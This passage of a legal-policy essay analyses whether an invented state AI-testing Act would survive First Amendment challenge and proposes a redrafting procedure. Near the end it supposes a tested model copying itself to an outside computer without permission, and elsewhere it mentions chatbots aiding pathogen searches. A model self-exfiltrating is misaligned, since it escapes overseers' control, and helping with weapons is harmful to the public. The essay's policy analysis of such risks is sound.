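The Act also works like a permit system. *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), which upheld a permit rule for large park events, requires even a content-neutral permit system to have clear standards and a way to challenge a refusal in court. "Unreasonable risk" is not a clear standard, and the Act lets a tester withhold approval indefinitely. A judge would probably uphold the testing requirement, at least for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but could well strike down the power to keep a model off the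 market.

### If the Act is content-based

The developer has a good argument that the Act isn't neutral. The tester reads the model's answers to check whether it will help with a biological weapon, and may block the model's release because of their content. That resembles the film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring cinemas to get a state board's approval before showing a film. The Court said a censor must bear the burden of proof and that a court must rule promptly.

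When strict scrutiny applies, the experts' disagreement counts against the state under *Brown*, and much of that disagreement would come from the tournament and Dr. Ortiz. A test result for the particular model the state wants to stop would carry more weight than any general evidence about AI, but the Act blocks every covered model before anyone has such a result.

The state also has to explain why it didn't use other measures. The committee's background paper describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The chatbots also helped them find DNA suppliers that might not screen orders. A developer would reply that the state could require the suppliers to screen orders, which restricts no speech and would also stop an attacker who had never used AI.

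The computing threshold is also a problem. In 2022, researchers altered a drug-design system to search for toxic molecules, and it proposed 40,000 potential chemical weapons in six hours. The system was a specialized tool rather than a frontier model, so the Act would almost certainly not cover anything like it. Newsom raised this objection when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. The Act as written would probably fail.

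### Adding a warning, thinning the record and ignoring the skeptics

Suppose the legislature also makes developers show every user the sentence "AI may cause human extinction." The developer would cite the survey and the tournament to show that the sentence is controversial, and a court would probably strike down the warning. Even the experts California consulted cautioned in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) that courts are less likely to uphold "highly subjective" disclosures. Whether the testing rule would survive without the warning depends on state law. It would help if the Act included a clause saying that each part should stand if another is struck down.

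If the record contains only the signed statement, the state still wins under rational-basis review. Under intermediate scrutiny it probably loses, because the signers gave no reasons that a judge could examine. Justice Souter would have sent the Erie case back for evidence, and he admitted that he had asked for too little in an earlier case about nude dancing. But most of the justices did not join him, and the ordinance survived on a thin record. A state that relied on that result would take a considerable risk, since the effects of strip clubs were already familiar, unlike those of an AI catastrophe.

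In the next variation, the record is complete except that the legislature never invited Dr. Ortiz or discussed the tournament. This makes no difference to a law on conduct. *Turner* doesn't expressly require balanced hearings, but a judge who defers because legislatures study problems well has less reason to defer to this one. The developer would call Dr. Ortiz as its own witness, and the state would have to answer her for the first time in court.

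Legislatures don't always neglect the skeptics, however. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of state committee reports on AI, found that the reports gave industry disproportionate weight and mostly left out the option of slowing or refusing AI. A committee could just as easily leave out people who think a testing law is too weak.

### When new evidence contradicts the record

Suppose the case reaches trial eighteen months after the Act passes. A new survey of AI researchers has a median of 2 percent instead of 10. A university has also run a trial in which untrained volunteers attempted harmless laboratory tasks. Those with a frontier model did no better than those with only the internet. (Both results are invented.)

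The Supreme Court acknowledged in *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938) that a challenger under rational-basis review may show that the facts behind a law no longer exist. But the developer would have to prove this beyond debate, and one survey and one trial are not enough to do so.

Intermediate scrutiny is more complicated. In the cable case, the U.S. Supreme Court cited evidence gathered after the vote as confirmation that Congress had been reasonable, and it did not treat contrary evidence as fatal. That favors the state, because a prediction can be reasonable when lawmakers make it and look doubtful later. The new survey is therefore a weak challenge. It replaces one set of opinions with another, and the legislature already knew that opinions differed.

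The laboratory trial is a stronger challenge because it contradicts a step in the state's argument. The state could answer that the trial was too small or tested an older model. If it had no answer, a judge might reasonably stop the state from enforcing the biological part of the Act, since an injunction governs future enforcement and need not depend on what legislators knew when they voted.

The Supreme Court took a similar view of old evidence in *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004). Congress had made it a crime for commercial websites to let minors see certain sexual material, and a trial judge had blocked the law. When the case reached the justices, the judge's factual findings were five years old. The Court objected that they did not reflect "current technological reality," which it called a serious flaw in any case about the internet. It kept the law blocked and sent the case back so that both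 sides could update the record. The government then had to prove that filtering software would protect children less effectively than the law. It could not, and the law never took effect. AI changes at least as quickly as the internet did, so a state under strict scrutiny should expect to need current evidence to prove its case.

New evidence can also help the state, but it might not make up for evidence the legislature should have had. In *Minority Television Project, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2012), a case about advertising on public television, one Ninth Circuit judge read *Turner* to require that at least some of the government's substantial evidence was before Congress when it acted. That opinion is no longer binding because a larger panel reheard the case. In the rehearing decision, *Minority Television Project v. FCC* (2013), McKeown, Callahan and Kozinski disagreed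 about the result, but McKeown's majority opinion upheld the advertising ban because substantial evidence before Congress supported it.

A state can't switch to a new purpose either. In *Kennedy v. Bremerton* (2022), a case about a football coach's prayers, the Supreme Court said the government's reasons for limiting First Amendment rights must be genuine and not invented for the lawsuit. The imaginary state could offer a newer study of cyberattacks, because preventing them was always one of its aims. But it couldn't abandon its aim of preventing catastrophe and defend the Act as a way to protect jobs.

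### A drafting procedure

The Act would be much easier to defend if the legislature had drafted it in four steps.

**1. The findings should name specific harms and a period.** They should not rely on extinction. One finding could be that by the end of 2031, a covered model is reasonably likely to help an unskilled attacker carry out a cyberattack that causes over $1 billion in damage. Each finding should cite the test or incident behind it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend concentrating on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with tools such as search engines. Following that advice would prepare the state for Dr. Ortiz's second objection.

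**2. A committee report should state each opposing expert's objection as the expert would, then answer it.** The committee could concede to Dr. Ortiz that nobody can check a forecast of extinction and explain that the Act doesn't depend on one. To answer the objection about search engines, it could cite research in which people using a model did better than people using only the internet. It should also invite witnesses who can explain the range of evidence, because a hearing with one advocate from each side would still lack an "honest broker." *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) distinguishes honest brokers, who widen the choice of policies and present diverse views, from "issue advocates," who offer evidence for a policy they favor.

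**3. Match the burden to the evidence.** The invented Act imposes the same wait for every danger, although the evidence for them is very uneven. A redrafted Act might look like this:

| Harm | Evidence | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Repeated tests and real incidents | Outside test before release, with a 30-day limit |
| Biological weapon | Laboratory studies with mixed results | Same test; a hold only if the model gives substantial help beyond the internet and a court promptly agrees |
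| Loss of control | Early signs in tests | Report test results and incidents; no hold |
| Extinction | Forecasts | No separate duty |

The computing threshold should be used only to decide which models need a test, because a developer can estimate computing power before training starts but can't know a model's abilities until afterward. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) similarly call the threshold an excellent first filter and suggest pairing it with tests of what models can do.

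**4. The Act should set a review date and name a reviewer.** The power to hold a model could lapse after three years unless the legislature renewed it on newer evidence. The Act should list what the reviewer must examine, such as whether testers found dangers the developers had missed and how many models were held for no good reason. Weil and colleagues point out that SB 1047's final draft could update its coverage only for inflation. They recommend a clause stating the law's purpose, so that an agency can adjust the threshold without extending the law to ordinary chatbots. A review date achieves little if the agency has no staff who understand the models. Experts surveyed for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI rules, thought that keeping such rules current depends mainly on institutions' capacity to enforce and update them.

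### Whether this asks for too much evidence

A legislator could object that every step demands more proof while the models keep improving. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell make that objection in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argue that companies facing regulation have often tried to postpone it by calling for more research, and they quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay." They also warn against trusting a clean record. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986.

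They respond by separating rules about what developers may do from rules about how developers do it. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt rules on testing, documentation and incident reports immediately, because those rules produce the missing evidence. Outside risk assessment is one of the fifteen such duties they list.

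The invented Act combines the two kinds of rule by requiring a test and forbidding release. This weakens one of their arguments for computing thresholds, that the worst result of covering a harmless model is usually some unnecessary paperwork. Under the Act, the developer of a harmless model could lose three months of sales. The redrafted version fits their reasoning better, though even a 30-day wait costs more than filling in a form.

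Bommasani and colleagues reach a similar position by a different argument. Their report took no side on any bill, and its reviewers included both Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, who disagree about how dangerous AI is. They acknowledge that experts dispute the probability of severe harm, but they reject the idea that policy must wait for the harm to occur. They argue that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that one would cause extensive harm. That is true, but physicists can make the prediction from a well-tested theory, and no such theory connects a model's test scores to a number of deaths. The example is a good answer to someone who demands a disaster first, but it doesn't show that a court should trust a forecast of one.

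The two camps are therefore closer than they sound. Bommasani and sixteen others argued in 2024 that policymakers should hold risks to a high standard of evidence before pursuing "highly committal" policy. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell criticized that article as vague and open to misuse, but they too would let a lack of evidence delay the most restrictive rules. Both groups want more disclosure and outside testing now.

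The procedure passes this test if the state doesn't wait for agreement about catastrophe before requiring testing and reporting. It would fail if a legislature refused to require tests until it had results that only those tests could provide. But Green's advice would not help a state under strict scrutiny, no matter how good its reasons for acting quickly.

The redrafted Act also leaves some risk, because it allows no hold for loss of control. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma," in which acting early may produce harmful policies and waiting may leave society exposed. The state could reduce this risk by writing its response into the law in advance. For example, if a tester saw a model copy itself to an outside computer without permission, the state could ask a court for a 30-day hold. Dr. Ortiz and Bengio could both support that rule, even if Dr. Ortiz expects this never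 to happen and Bengio expects it soon.
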